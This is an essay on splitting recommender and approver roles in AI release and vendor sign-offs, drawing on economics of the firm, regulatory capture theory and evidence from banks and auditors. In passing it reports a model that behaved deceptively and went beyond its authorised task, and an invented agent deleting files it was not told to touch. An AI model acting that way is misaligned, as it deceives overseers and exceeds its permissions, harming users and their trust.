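# Separating recommender and approver in internal sign-off for AI releases and vendor choices

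## Who recommends, who approves, and what decision capture is

A sign-off is the internal procedure that an organisation completes before it releases an AI model or buys an AI system from a vendor. Someone has to judge whether the system is safe enough, and someone has to decide whether to release or buy it. One person can do both, or the organisation can split the jobs between a recommender, who assesses the evidence and gives advice, and an approver, who makes the binding decision. Organisations usually split them because they worry that whoever gains from the release will influence the judgement of its safety.

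Suppose a company has promised its customers a new model on 14 October. The product team is the proposer, because it wants the release and gains if it goes through. On 21 September it files a request with its own test results attached. The safety group is the recommender. It runs the model as an agent on 200 long office tasks, and in four of them the model deletes files that nobody told it to touch. The group doesn't have time to find out whether the test set-up caused the deletions or the model tends to do this, so it recommends approval only if the model ships without the ability to change customers' files. The product team objects that customers are paying for that ability.

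The chief operating officer is the approver. She hears both sides and approves the release for 14 October with file access included and some extra monitoring in place of the condition. This is an override, a decision that departs from the recommendation. In November the board's risk committee, which is the overseer, reads the advice and the decision side by side. It can ask why they differ and, in this company, order the product team to withdraw the feature.

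The case is invented but plausible. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned the launch for October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond the authorised task without checking back. The decision came just before a developer conference where OpenAI had presented new products in earlier years. Rai quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, on where the model fell short, but does not identify who recommended shelving it and who had the power to do so. Jain may have done either, or both. This matters to anyone judging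 the sign-off from outside, because a safety head who can block a launch is in a different position from one whose advice a chief executive happened to take.

A purchase involves the same roles. The department that wants the tool proposes it, a panel of evaluators makes a recommendation, and an official with authority to sign the contract approves the purchase.

### Managing a decision and controlling it

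The standard vocabulary for dividing up decisions comes from the economics of the firm. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) break a decision into four steps. Initiation is drafting a proposal, ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead, implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring and rewarding the performance of the people involved. Since the same people usually initiate and implement, Fama and Jensen group those two steps as decision management. They group ratification and monitoring as decision control. Their standard for separating the two is fairly modest, requiring only that no individual have exclusive rights to both management and control of the same decision. So a head of engineering may propose one release and decide whether to approve another.

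When one person owns and runs a firm, that person bears the loss from a bad decision. In a large company, managers choose projects with other people's money and lose little if a project fails. The loss falls on the "residual claimants", who have a right to whatever is left once the firm has paid everyone else. In a listed company, these are the shareholders. Where the people managing a decision do not bear a major share of its effects on wealth, Fama and Jensen expect them to make choices that suit themselves. They therefore expect the organisations that survive to be those in which somebody else ratifies and monitors decisions. At the top of such systems there is commonly a board, with the power to hire, dismiss and pay the top managers and to ratify and monitor important decisions. In a sign-off, the overseer has the board's role.

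Fama and Jensen do not expect separation everywhere. Sometimes only one or two people have the detailed knowledge a decision needs, and it is hard to pass on. Giving control to an outsider would waste that knowledge, so it is more efficient to make the deciders the owners, as in a family firm or a small partnership. Size does not reliably identify these organisations. Fama and Jensen class even a small research university as complex, because knowledge is scattered among faculty and administrators, but a large mutual fund as noncomplex. They expect nonprofits to separate management from control even when small and noncomplex, because the people who run them do not bear the losses.

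The evidence for all this is that corporations, big professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits have all adopted boards and hierarchies that ratify what others initiate. Fama and Jensen did not measure whether separated decisions turned out better than combined ones.

Fama and Jensen's scheme fits AI releases awkwardly because it concerns losses to investors, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on users and on people who never used it. On their account, an owner who runs a small AI company needs no separate controller because the owner bears the financial losses. But that owner does not bear the harm to strangers, so the exemption for small owner-run firms does not carry over to safety. The underlying reason for separation, that the people deciding do not bear the losses, applies with more force. For the same reason, a board can control its managers very well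 on the shareholders' behalf and still want to release an unsafe model.

The other difficulty is that the scheme has no role for the recommender. A safety group that tests a model and writes advice neither initiates the release nor ratifies it. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the product team manages the decision, and the approver and the board control it. Separating recommender from approver divides the ratification step itself. Their argument for keeping proposers away from ratification does not by itself show that this second separation helps, so it has to be justified on other grounds. Weighing test evidence takes time and skill that an executive may lack, and an executive will find it harder to quietly ignore bad news once somebody else has put it in writing.

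### What decision capture is

Decision capture occurs when a decision with one stated purpose, such as safety, in fact serves the interest of a party to it. The idea comes from the study of government agencies. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Under their demanding standard of proof, a person who alleges capture should state what the public interest required, in a form that argument or evidence could refute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to account for an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that an industry benefits from a regulation is not enough,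 since coincidence, error or a sound rule could produce the same result.

The first two of these tests apply easily to a sign-off. A release threshold that the company writes down before testing begins serves as the public-interest standard, and a series of approvals that miss the threshold in the proposer's favour counts as the shift. The definition of decision capture leaves out intent. Carpenter and Moss need intent because they are deciding whether to accuse someone, but a company that examines its own sign-off mostly wants to know whether its safety decisions are still about safety. A review that lost two weeks because a training run finished late suits the product team just as well as one that somebody shortened deliberately. Carpenter and Moss think that people already diagnose capture far too readily, and a test without intent makes that mistake easier. A single approval that pleases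 the product team does not prove capture, because the model may have been safe.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special interests reduce the benefit of a regulation but the public is still better off with it than without it. They call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. A weakly captured sign-off still stops some bad releases and is worth repairing. A strongly captured one stops almost none and makes them look properly reviewed. Carpenter and Moss reprint an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon afterwards US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the new railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission's supervision satisfied the public and was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss add that the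 letter records only one interested observer's prediction and does not show that the railroads controlled the commission. It does illustrate why a proposer might welcome a review with no real power.

Capture can reach a sign-off by four routes:

- Interest: the approver's annual bonus depends on an October launch.
- Appointment: the approver picks the head of the safety group and can dismiss them.
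- Information: the product team runs all the tests and hands the safety group a summary.
- Time: the safety group receives the final model on Thursday for a launch on Monday.

Separating the recommender from the approver mainly guards against self-interest, and it works only if the organisation also makes sure the recommender's pay doesn't depend on the launch. If the approver appoints the recommender, the separation can fail even when no one gives an improper instruction, because a recommender who owes the job to the approver can work out what advice will be welcome. Fama and Jensen saw a similar danger at the top of the firm, and they expect a board to protect senior managers from dismissal by their colleagues so that it keeps hearing bad news.

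Information is probably the hardest of the four to fix. The people who trained a model know it best, and their knowledge is the detailed, hard-to-transfer kind that Fama and Jensen put at the centre of their theory. Any recommender outside the team therefore starts out knowing less. A safety group can be honest, well paid and secure in its posts, and still endorse the proposer's account of the model. Time pressure makes this worse, because independent tests are the slow part of a review and a short deadline cuts them out.

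### Advice, joint approval and veto

How well a recommendation can prevent any of this depends on how binding it is. In the advisory model, the approver may decide against the recommender, as the chief operating officer did in the invented case. Fama and Jensen note that parish councils in the Roman Catholic Church are only advisory, whereas many Protestant congregations have lay councils that ratify how the church spends its money. In joint approval, two or more people must all agree before the decision stands. Someone with a veto can stop a decision, but it can stand without their agreement if they don't use the veto.

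Joint approval and a veto both let a second person block a release by objecting, so people often treat them as the same thing. They differ when that person does nothing, because the release needs their signature under joint approval but goes ahead by default under a veto. Under a veto, cutting the time for review therefore favours the proposer. Neither arrangement lets a recommender force a release that the approver does not want.

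Two older control principles, often cited in support of all three arrangements, have different requirements. Segregation of duties divides different tasks among different people so that nobody can make an error or commit fraud and then hide it. Fama and Jensen give the auditors' textbook example of a clerk who bills customers and so should not also receive or record their payments. The four-eyes principle requires at least two people to take part in the same act before it counts. If two managers from the same product team both sign a release form, they satisfy the four-eyes principle but do not segregate duties.

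| | Advisory model | Joint approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommender objects | The approver may release anyway | No release | No release |
| The recommender never responds | A release would bypass the sign-off | No release | The release goes ahead |
| The recommender is in favour, the approver against | No release | No release | No release |
| Segregation of duties | Yes, if different people assess and decide | Only if the signatories hold different jobs | Yes, if the veto holder is outside the proposing team |
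| Four eyes | No, one person can bind the organisation | Yes | Only if the veto holder really looks |

German banks must use joint approval for loans that carry significant risk. MaRisk, the minimum requirements for risk management set by the financial supervisor BaFin, requires two positive votes for such a loan, one from the front office, which brings in the business, and one from the back office, which does not. BaFin's *Erläuterungen zu dem MaRisk in der Fassung vom 16.08.2021* (2021) specifies that where a committee decides, its voting rules must ensure that the front office cannot outvote the back office. If the votes differ, the bank rejects the loan or passes it to a higher level of authority. The back office's signature must not be an "uncritical, complimentary" one.

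BaFin's rules narrow the appointment route to capture by keeping the two offices separate up to and including the management board, so the board member responsible for winning business does not also direct the people who check it. The rules only partly address the information route. The back-office voter must have access to all material credit documents, but the check need not repeat work the front office has already done. It tests whether the case for the loan is understandable and justifiable.

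Even in this scheme the votes are sometimes advisory, because a member of the management board may decide against them within a personal credit authority. The bank must then highlight the decision in its risk report. Banks may also require only one vote on loans that they class as immaterial in risk, such as standardised retail lending. In the 2021 text, a bank with no more than €100 million in credit, two board members and a simply structured loan business could drop the separation if the board itself processed and approved the risky loans. In April 2026 BaFin published a draft that, according to a summary on Mondaq, would let banks with total assets of up to €1 billion do without the two approvals where senior management takes a direct part in granting such loans. Both versions exempt banks that resemble Fama and Jensen's noncomplex firm. For an AI company, the retail exemption is a more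 useful example than these exemptions for small banks, because it scales the procedure to the risk of the individual decision, and a very small company can release a very risky model.

Anyone who sets up or has to judge a sign-off process faces three questions. The first is how to assign the roles and how much force to give the recommendation. The second is whether separating the roles reduces capture. The practice is popular, but Schickora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* found more corrupt behaviour with the four-eyes principle than without it in a laboratory corruption game. The third is what an organisation gains, where the approver may overrule the recommendation, by recording each override and later checking who was right.

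## When a second body catches errors and when it does not

Suppose a company's teams propose 40 AI releases and purchases over two years. Thirty are sound and ten are unsafe, but nobody can tell in advance which are which. Any body that reviews them approves a sound proposal with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. If one body decides alone, it approves on average 30 × 0.9 = 27 sound proposals and 10 × 0.2 = 2 unsafe ones.

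The company then adds a second body, just as good as the first, and requires both to approve. If the two make mistakes independently, they approve a sound proposal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which gives 24.3 sound releases and 0.4 unsafe ones. The second body stops 1.6 of the 2 unsafe proposals that the first let through, but it also blocks 2.7 sound ones. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, the second body is worth adding if an unsafe release does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a sound one does good (2.7 ÷ 1.6).

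Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares this kind of arrangement, a "hierarchy", with a "polyarchy", where approval from any one body is enough. In a polyarchy of two, a proposal fails only if both bodies refuse it. A sound one passes with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 and an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the company releases 29.7 sound and 3.6 unsafe. Few companies would choose a polyarchy for safety decisions, but a company has one wherever a team can take a rejected proposal to another reviewer.

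The second body has to be able to tell sound from unsafe among the proposals the first has already passed, because an extra hurdle is not enough by itself. If the company rejected one in ten of the first body's approvals at random, it would also end up with 24.3 sound releases, but 1.8 unsafe ones would remain.

### An approver who copies, and one who overrules

Now suppose the approver has time to study only one file in five and copies the recommender's decision on the other 80%. An unsafe proposal gets past the recommender with probability 0.2, and then past her with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, because she either copies the approval or makes the same mistake herself. On average, 10 × 0.2 × 0.84 = 1.68 unsafe proposals and 30 × 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 26.5 sound ones get through. Although every release carries two signatures, the second stops an average of only about a third of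 an unsafe proposal in two years.

Sharing evidence has the same effect as copying. If both bodies read the same test report and the tests missed a flaw, two careful reviewers from different departments will both approve. Separate reporting lines and pay make the reviewers independent of each other, but their errors can be independent only if they use separate evidence or at least examine the same evidence in different ways.

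So far both bodies have had to agree, but in the advisory model the approver can also turn a no into a yes. Suppose she accepts every yes and overrules a quarter of the noes. The recommender passes 2 of the 10 unsafe proposals and refuses 8. The approver overrules 2 of those 8, so the company makes 4 unsafe releases, twice as many as if the recommender had decided alone. If she also overrules a quarter of the 3 noes on sound proposals, she adds an average of 0.75 sound releases. She would do just as well, on average, by overruling a quarter of the refusals at random.

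| Arrangement | Sound proposals passed (of 30) | Unsafe proposals passed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 27 | 2 |
| Two independent bodies, both must agree | 24.3 | 0.4 |
| Two independent bodies, either may approve | 29.7 | 3.6 |
| Both must agree, approver copies 80% of the time | 26.5 | 1.68 |
| Approver accepts every yes and overrules a quarter of the noes | 27.75 | 4 |

### Advice from someone who wants a different outcome

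These calculations assume that the probabilities stay the same whoever else is in the chain. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014) point out that Sah and Stiglitz left out how experts change their reports to suit the organisation around them. A recommender who knows that somebody else will act on the advice has a reason to slant it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the basic model of biased advice. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. For example, a safety group might know how many weeks of further testing a model needs, with any figure from 0 to 10 equally likely. The approver wants exactly that many weeks, but the group always wants one more. If she took the group's figure at face value, the group would add a week. Knowing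 this, she would subtract one, and the group would then add two, so she cannot believe any exact figure it gives.

A vaguer message can still be believed. The group reports "a little" if the model needs less than 3 weeks and "a lot" if it needs more, and the approver responds with the middle of each range, 1.5 weeks or 6.5. When the true need is exactly 3 weeks, the group would like 4, and both responses miss that by 2.5, so it gains nothing by moving the boundary. Crawford and Sobel prove that, under their assumptions, informative advice always reveals only which range the truth lies in. They also show that, in one sense, advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer. In the example, if the group wanted 2.5 or more weeks beyond the true need, the approver would not believe anything it told her.

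Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that she should let the group decide if the conflict of interest is small relative to her own uncertainty. In the example, if the group decides, every model gets one week too many from her point of view. If she keeps the decision and works from "a little" and "a lot", her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 1.8 weeks. Letting the group decide is better until it wants about 2.9 extra weeks, at which point she would do equally well by ignoring it and ordering five weeks for every model. Dessein adds that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto is usually worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

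Later work has narrowed both findings. Deimen and Szalay (2017) model an expert who chooses what to learn. If he will make the decision himself, he studies whatever bears on his own preferred action, but if he has to persuade someone else, he may gather information that is equally useful to both of them. In problems where this happens, advice outperforms delegation. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes the result on vetoes. In his model, the prospect of a veto can keep the agent from proposing certain low-quality projects, so a veto can beat delegation even when the agent is only slightly biased.

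Many sign-offs end in a yes or no, unlike a testing period, whose length can vary. Garfagnini and colleagues study the yes-or-no case with an adviser who leans towards acceptance, like a loan officer whose pay depends on completed loans. Adviser and approver lose equally from a bad project, but the adviser gains more from a good one and so is willing to accept weaker projects. An approver with no evidence of her own can only follow the advice or ignore it. She follows a yes as long as the projects the adviser recommends are worth having on average. When she does, the outcome is the same as if the adviser made the decision.

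Suppose that, among the 40 proposals, one unsafe release does six times as much harm as a sound one does good, and that reviewers get the simplest kind of signal Garfagnini and colleagues use, which is less accurate than the 0.9 and 0.2 above. If the approver could see the adviser's evidence, she would pass about 16.7 sound proposals and 1.1 unsafe ones, for a net value of 10 sound releases. An adviser who values a sound release twice as highly as she does will recommend 22.5 sound and 2.5 unsafe proposals, for a net value of 7.5, so she still does best to follow the advice. An adviser who values a sound release four times as highly will recommend 26.7 sound and 4.4 unsafe, for a net value of zero. If the adviser values sound releases more highly than that, she refuses everything. A biased adviser can therefore keep full influence over the approver until the advice becomes worthless to her.

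An approver with evidence of her own is in a stronger position. She accepts when her evidence is very good, refuses when it is very bad, and follows the recommendation in between. Garfagnini and colleagues find that she does better by taking advice this way than by handing the doubtful cases to the adviser, and that handing them over works better than a vote in which both must agree. Joint approval works worst because the adviser's yes counts only if the approver also votes yes, so the adviser can be less careful.

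That result weakens the case for joint approval, but it depends on who has the conflict of interest. In all these models, the approver's preferences define success and the adviser is biased. With an AI release, the approver is often the biased one, because she answers for revenue while the safety group gains little from the launch. "Advice beats delegation" then means only that advice is better for the approver. If she leans towards release, her freedom to overrule the safety group is itself a danger, and the case for requiring the group's agreement is much stronger.

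### Why a sensible approver may rubber-stamp

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which of several projects is worth doing, and either may fail. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If she fails and the subordinate succeeds, she accepts his proposal, because it is good for her on average and choosing blindly would probably be worse. Aghion and Tirole write that an uninformed superior "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal, which gives the subordinate real authority even though she keeps formal authority.

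On this account, an approver will rubber-stamp a proposal if she has not found out enough to judge it herself and the recommender's interests overlap with hers enough to make his proposal better than her alternatives, even if no one is lazy or corrupt.

The superior raises her effort until its marginal cost equals (1 − α*e*)*B*, where *B* is her gain from her favourite project, α is the share of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *e* is the probability that his inquiry succeeds. The subordinate raises his effort until its marginal cost equals (1 − *E*)*b*, where *E* is the probability that her inquiry succeeds and *b* is his gain from getting his way. Suppose he succeeds 90% of the time and his favourite project gives her 80% of what hers would. Success in her own inquiry is then worth only 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of *B* to her, before subtracting the cost of her effort.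 If his favourite gave her only 30%, it would be worth 73%. An approver with a competent and trusted safety group therefore has good reason to stop reading the files.

In the second equation, the more the superior checks, the more often she replaces the subordinate's choice with her own, and the less he gains from his own research. Aghion and Tirole limit this to decisions where nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Where everybody knows what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more checking makes people behave better. By that reasoning, a second check on whether a model met a fixed test threshold should keep the first reviewer honest. But a second body that often overrides the first one's judgement could discourage it from searching for unknown faults. This discouragement may be weaker for a safety group than for a division manager with a pet project, because safety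 staff usually care about finding the fault as well as getting their way.

Overload and urgency both make an approver more likely to sign off with little or no checking. A superior with more subordinates has less attention for each. In the version of Aghion and Tirole's model with a deadline, the product becomes obsolete on a known date and each day of investigation reduces profit, so the superior investigates less thoroughly when the product's life is shorter. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking. Aghion and Tirole also suggest, without working it out formally, that a subordinate whose project would not suit the superior might submit it late to reduce the risk that she overrules it. She would then be right to give a late proposal extra attention, although an approver who receives a file two days before launch usually gives it less.

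An approver's power to overrule can also reduce the information she receives. When interests diverge, a subordinate who tells his superior what he knows makes it easier for her to investigate and reject his choice, so he may keep quiet. Aghion and Tirole similarly warn against measuring real authority by simply counting how often a superior overrules, because subordinates do not put forward proposals they expect to be rejected. An approver who always follows the advice may be rubber-stamping it, or the recommender may have learned to write only what she will accept.

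### Collusion between the reviewer and the reviewed

An adviser in these models may be biased, but no one bribes him. Tirole added bribery in a 1986 model of hierarchy, in which a supervisor watches an agent on a principal's behalf. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence the agent wants hidden, and the agent can offer something in return for silence. To prevent the deal, the principal has to make an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent's best offer. Inside a company the offer is unlikely to be cash, but a product team can offer goodwill, an easier working life or a job later on.

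In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to collusion before monitoring, in which the agent rewards the supervisor for not monitoring at all. In a sign-off, this would be a safety group that agrees to a light test plan. Nobody runs the test that would have produced a bad result, so there is nothing to suppress, and a later reader of the file finds nothing missing. Bac and Kucuksenel conclude that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Some of the most important tests for AI models are slow and expensive and often find nothing, so a company that relies on them can't count on that exception.

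Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior*, show that splitting regulatory tasks and monitoring among several regulators can protect against capture even if every one of them is self-interested, because each has less discretion to abuse. Their central condition is that the regulators make collusive offers the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. Competition between them then makes collusion easier to deter, and social welfare rises.

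The theorem concerns several supervisors who each do part of the monitoring, which does not describe a sign-off with one safety group and one executive. If the safety group runs every test and the executive reads its summary, a product team needs to win over only the safety group to get approval. The argument applies better where one group tests for misuse and another for unauthorised actions, or where the approver can order her own tests.

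Dividing supervision has a drawback in these models too. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) finds that a second regulator reduces both efficiency and the extra profit that the firm makes from knowing more than its regulators. Martimort explains that governments nevertheless have several regulators because their ability to commit themselves is limited. The same reasoning suggests that a company that reliably keeps to its release thresholds needs a second body less than one that rewrites them as the launch date approaches.

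### What separation costs

Delay is the easiest drawback to measure. When both bodies must agree, the second has to read the 29 proposals that passed the first. If each proposal waits a week, the second review adds 29 weeks of waiting and stops 1.6 unsafe releases, or about 18 weeks for each one stopped. If the approver copies the recommender's decision 80% of the time and each file still waits a week, that figure rises to about 91 weeks. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, list the hours that decisions take among the negative features of committees. The second body can also reduce safety, since one of the 2.7 sound proposals it rejects may be a repair to a model already in use.

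Each body may also check less carefully because it counts on the other. Suppose each approves unsafe proposals with probability 0.45 and sound ones with probability 0.95. Together they pass 30 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 27.1 sound proposals and 10 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 2.0 unsafe ones. This is about the same result as one careful body achieved alone, but the company now pays for two. If something goes wrong, each can also blame the other for signing off.

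In Aghion and Tirole's model, when several superiors split the return from a project, each checks less because she does all the work of her own checking but receives only part of the benefit. The group as a whole finds out less than a single superior would if checking gets harder only gradually for each person, but more if one person soon reaches a limit. A second body is therefore more likely to help with a review that one team could not finish alone than with one that a single team could do thoroughly with a little more effort.

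The approver may also know less than the recommender. Say she approves sound proposals with probability 0.9, as before, but unsafe ones with probability 0.6. Under joint approval she still rejects 2.7 sound proposals, and 10 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.2 unsafe ones get through. She stops 0.8 unsafe proposals, while an equally skilled body would stop 1.6. Her review is therefore worth having only if an unsafe release does at least about 3.4 times as much harm as a sound one does good. If she ignored the recommendation and decided alone, 6 unsafe proposals would pass. Fama and Jensen's point about knowledge that is hard to pass on applies strongly here, because a recommender can hand over a test report much more easily than the experience needed to doubt it.

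### When separation should help

Whether a second body reduces errors depends a good deal on how disagreements are resolved. Suppose the two bodies make independent errors, and each approves 90% of sound proposals and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 30 sound and 10 unsafe proposals, the recommender says yes and the approver no to an average of 2.7 sound and 1.6 unsafe ones. The averages are the same when the recommender says no and the approver yes. So if an unsafe release does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a sound one does good, the company should refuse in both cases. To overturn a refusal, the approver therefore needs evidence that the recommender did not have, or a change to the proposal that removes the objection. Separation should reduce unsafe releases if the procedure enforces this requirement, and it may increase them if the approver can overrule a refusal without either.

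The approver's review is worth doing only if she has a source of evidence besides the recommender's summary and enough time to use it on the cases that matter. An executive who signs 40 files a year would do better to study the eight riskiest closely than to skim them all. For low-risk proposals, the company may lose little by letting the recommender decide alone, provided the recommender has no stake in approval.

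Whether a second body catches errors depends as much on the interests of the recommender and approver as on their skill. If the recommender is more biased, an approver with her own evidence protects the company, and she should keep the final say. If the approver has more to gain from the launch, separation protects safety only when the recommender can withhold a required agreement, or when someone above the approver reads the advice and can reverse her decision. A second signature adds little if the product team can reward or punish both the recommender and the approver.

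## What studies of banks, auditors and laboratory groups found

Banks provide some of the best evidence on whether a second judgement changes outcomes, because they make thousands of similar decisions and learn within a couple of years which were mistakes. Studies of pollution audits and laboratory games add evidence on what happens when the second person has the wrong incentives.

### A second approver for risky mortgages

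Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied 76,372 mortgage applications that a large European bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. A loan officer entered each applicant's details into the bank's system, which produced a rating from 1 (best) to 12 and calculated the loan as a percentage of the home's value. The officer could approve low-risk combinations of the two alone, but riskier ones, 11% of the total, also needed a risk manager's agreement. The bank rewarded loan officers for the volume of lending, so they had a stake in getting the loans they proposed approved. The risk managers had no such stake, because they drew a fixed salary, and they took the blame if too many loans defaulted.

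The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers. They read the electronic file, emailed and called the loan officer, and usually decided within a day or two. One refused an application because the file counted the rent from the applicant's flat twice. Another asked for the CVs of a young couple on fixed-term contracts and approved the loan after seeing their degrees and internships.

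Risk managers received the riskier cases, so simply comparing loans with and without this review is misleading. Of the reviewed loans, 3.18% defaulted within 24 months, against 2.81% of the others. Berg therefore looked at loans close to the cutoff for review, which the bank moved in May 2009. Before then, risk managers reviewed only loans for more than 100% of the home's value. Afterwards they also reviewed loans for 90–100% of the value if the applicant's rating was 6, 7 or 8, along with some smaller loans to applicants rated 8. Applicants rated 5 are only slightly safer than those rated 6, so without a review the 6s should default a little more often.

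| Rating (loans for 90–100% of the home's value) | Defaults, Feb 2008 – Apr 2009 | Defaults, May 2009 – Sep 2011 | Risk manager's approval needed from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 5.26% | 3.42% | No |
| 5 | 9.36% | 4.36% | No |
| 6 | 14.15% | 2.54% | Yes |
| 7 | 17.44% | 3.46% | Yes |
| 8 | 15.97% | 4.84% | Yes |

In the first period, the 6s defaulted more often than the 5s, but they defaulted less often once risk managers began reviewing them. Defaults among the 5s also fell by more than half, although the bank hadn't changed how it handled them, so part of the improvement came from something else, such as the economy. If the 6s had improved only as much as the 5s, about 6.6% of them would have defaulted in the second period, but the actual rate was about 60% lower.

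Berg's formal estimates are close to this. Among 4,013 loans near the cutoff, review cut the odds of default by 66%, or about 2.8 percentage points. The comparison over time, based on 31,603 loans, gives a reduction of about 60%. The published version, Berg (2015), reports a fall in defaults of more than 50%.

Loan officers could have undermined the comparison by adjusting an applicant's figures to turn a 6 into a 5 and avoid review. That would have concentrated the worst applicants among the unreviewed loans and made review look more effective than it was. The bank's system kept the officers' first entries as well as the final ones, so Berg could classify each loan by its first entries. The estimated effect shrank from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9, which suggests that officers did some of this but not enough to explain the result. The corrected estimate is also less certain and is statistically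 significant only at the 10% level. In conference slides from May 2014, Berg described a separate test for manipulation around the cutoff as borderline.

Loan officers seem to have manipulated applications more where no second person looked at the file. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) examined lending decisions that rested entirely on figures entered by officers, whose pay again depended on volume. They found that officers increasingly ran an application several times to get it over the cutoff, and that loans with more trials were more likely to default. A product team that can rerun a safety test until the model passes has the same opportunity, unless the recommender sees the earlier runs.

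The risk managers' review halved defaults, even though they approved about 80% of the applications that reached them. If refusals alone caused the drop, the refused loans would have defaulted at three times the average rate. With an average of 6%, for example, the accepted 80% would default at 3% and the refused 20% at 18%. Risk managers may have been that good at picking out bad loans. In the slides, however, Berg compares them to the devil's advocate in the Catholic Church's process for making saints, who rarely defeats a candidate but whose presence is enough to keep the other side honest. Berg was still gathering evidence for this explanation in 2014. If it is right, it supports Aghion and Tirole's warning against judging an approver's influence by how often she refuses.

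The review also reduced the bank's lending. Only 28% of the applications that needed a risk manager's review became loans, against 43% of the others. Assuming that review caused the whole gap, Berg roughly calculates that the lost loans would have defaulted at twice the average rate. If the average default rate was 5%, the bank gave up nine loans that would have been repaid for each one that would have defaulted. Berg still thinks the lost loans would probably have been unprofitable, because the bank's margin was only about 1% a year.

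DeYoung (2014), in *Session on "Risk Management"*, pointed out that the bank extended the review during a downturn, when mortgage defaults were very high, and asked whether it would be worth its cost in better times. He also noted that nobody knew how the change had affected the bank's earnings, growth or loan officer turnover.

It is also hard to tell why the review worked. Berg credits the opposing incentives of the two jobs. The effect was about the same for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, which counts against the idea that risk managers only made up for beginners' mistakes. But that comparison is imprecise, and it doesn't measure how skilled the risk managers were. It is unclear whether a second reader on the same volume bonus would also have caught the double-counted rent.

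### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must send the environmental regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, but the High Court included several safeguards when it set up the system in 1996. For example, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its licence.

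For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. The auditors had reported 7% of readings for particulate matter in chimney smoke as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

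With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
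- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the pollution limits. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Better auditors don't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. Average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

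The experiment shows what changes when an auditor no longer depends on the plant it audits. It does not measure the effect of adding an auditor, because every plant was already supposed to have one. Auditors under the old system were qualified, rotated and at risk of losing their licences, but their reports were so unreliable that the regulator's review of them was mostly a formality. A company is in much the same position if its product team chooses and pays its outside testers, whatever their credentials, or if its head of product decides the safety group's budget.

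Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package and cannot say how much each contributed. They doubt that the parts would work alone. If nobody checked their work, auditors could keep the higher pay or hand it back to the plant, and surprise checks would do little if an auditor still won business by being lenient. There is some evidence that accuracy pay helped by itself. When it began, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, but that estimate compares one year with the next, without random assignment.

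Only the repeat measurements resemble an extra oversight body, because they add a second check on the auditor's work. They covered only a fifth of readings, but auditors could not know which readings would be repeated.

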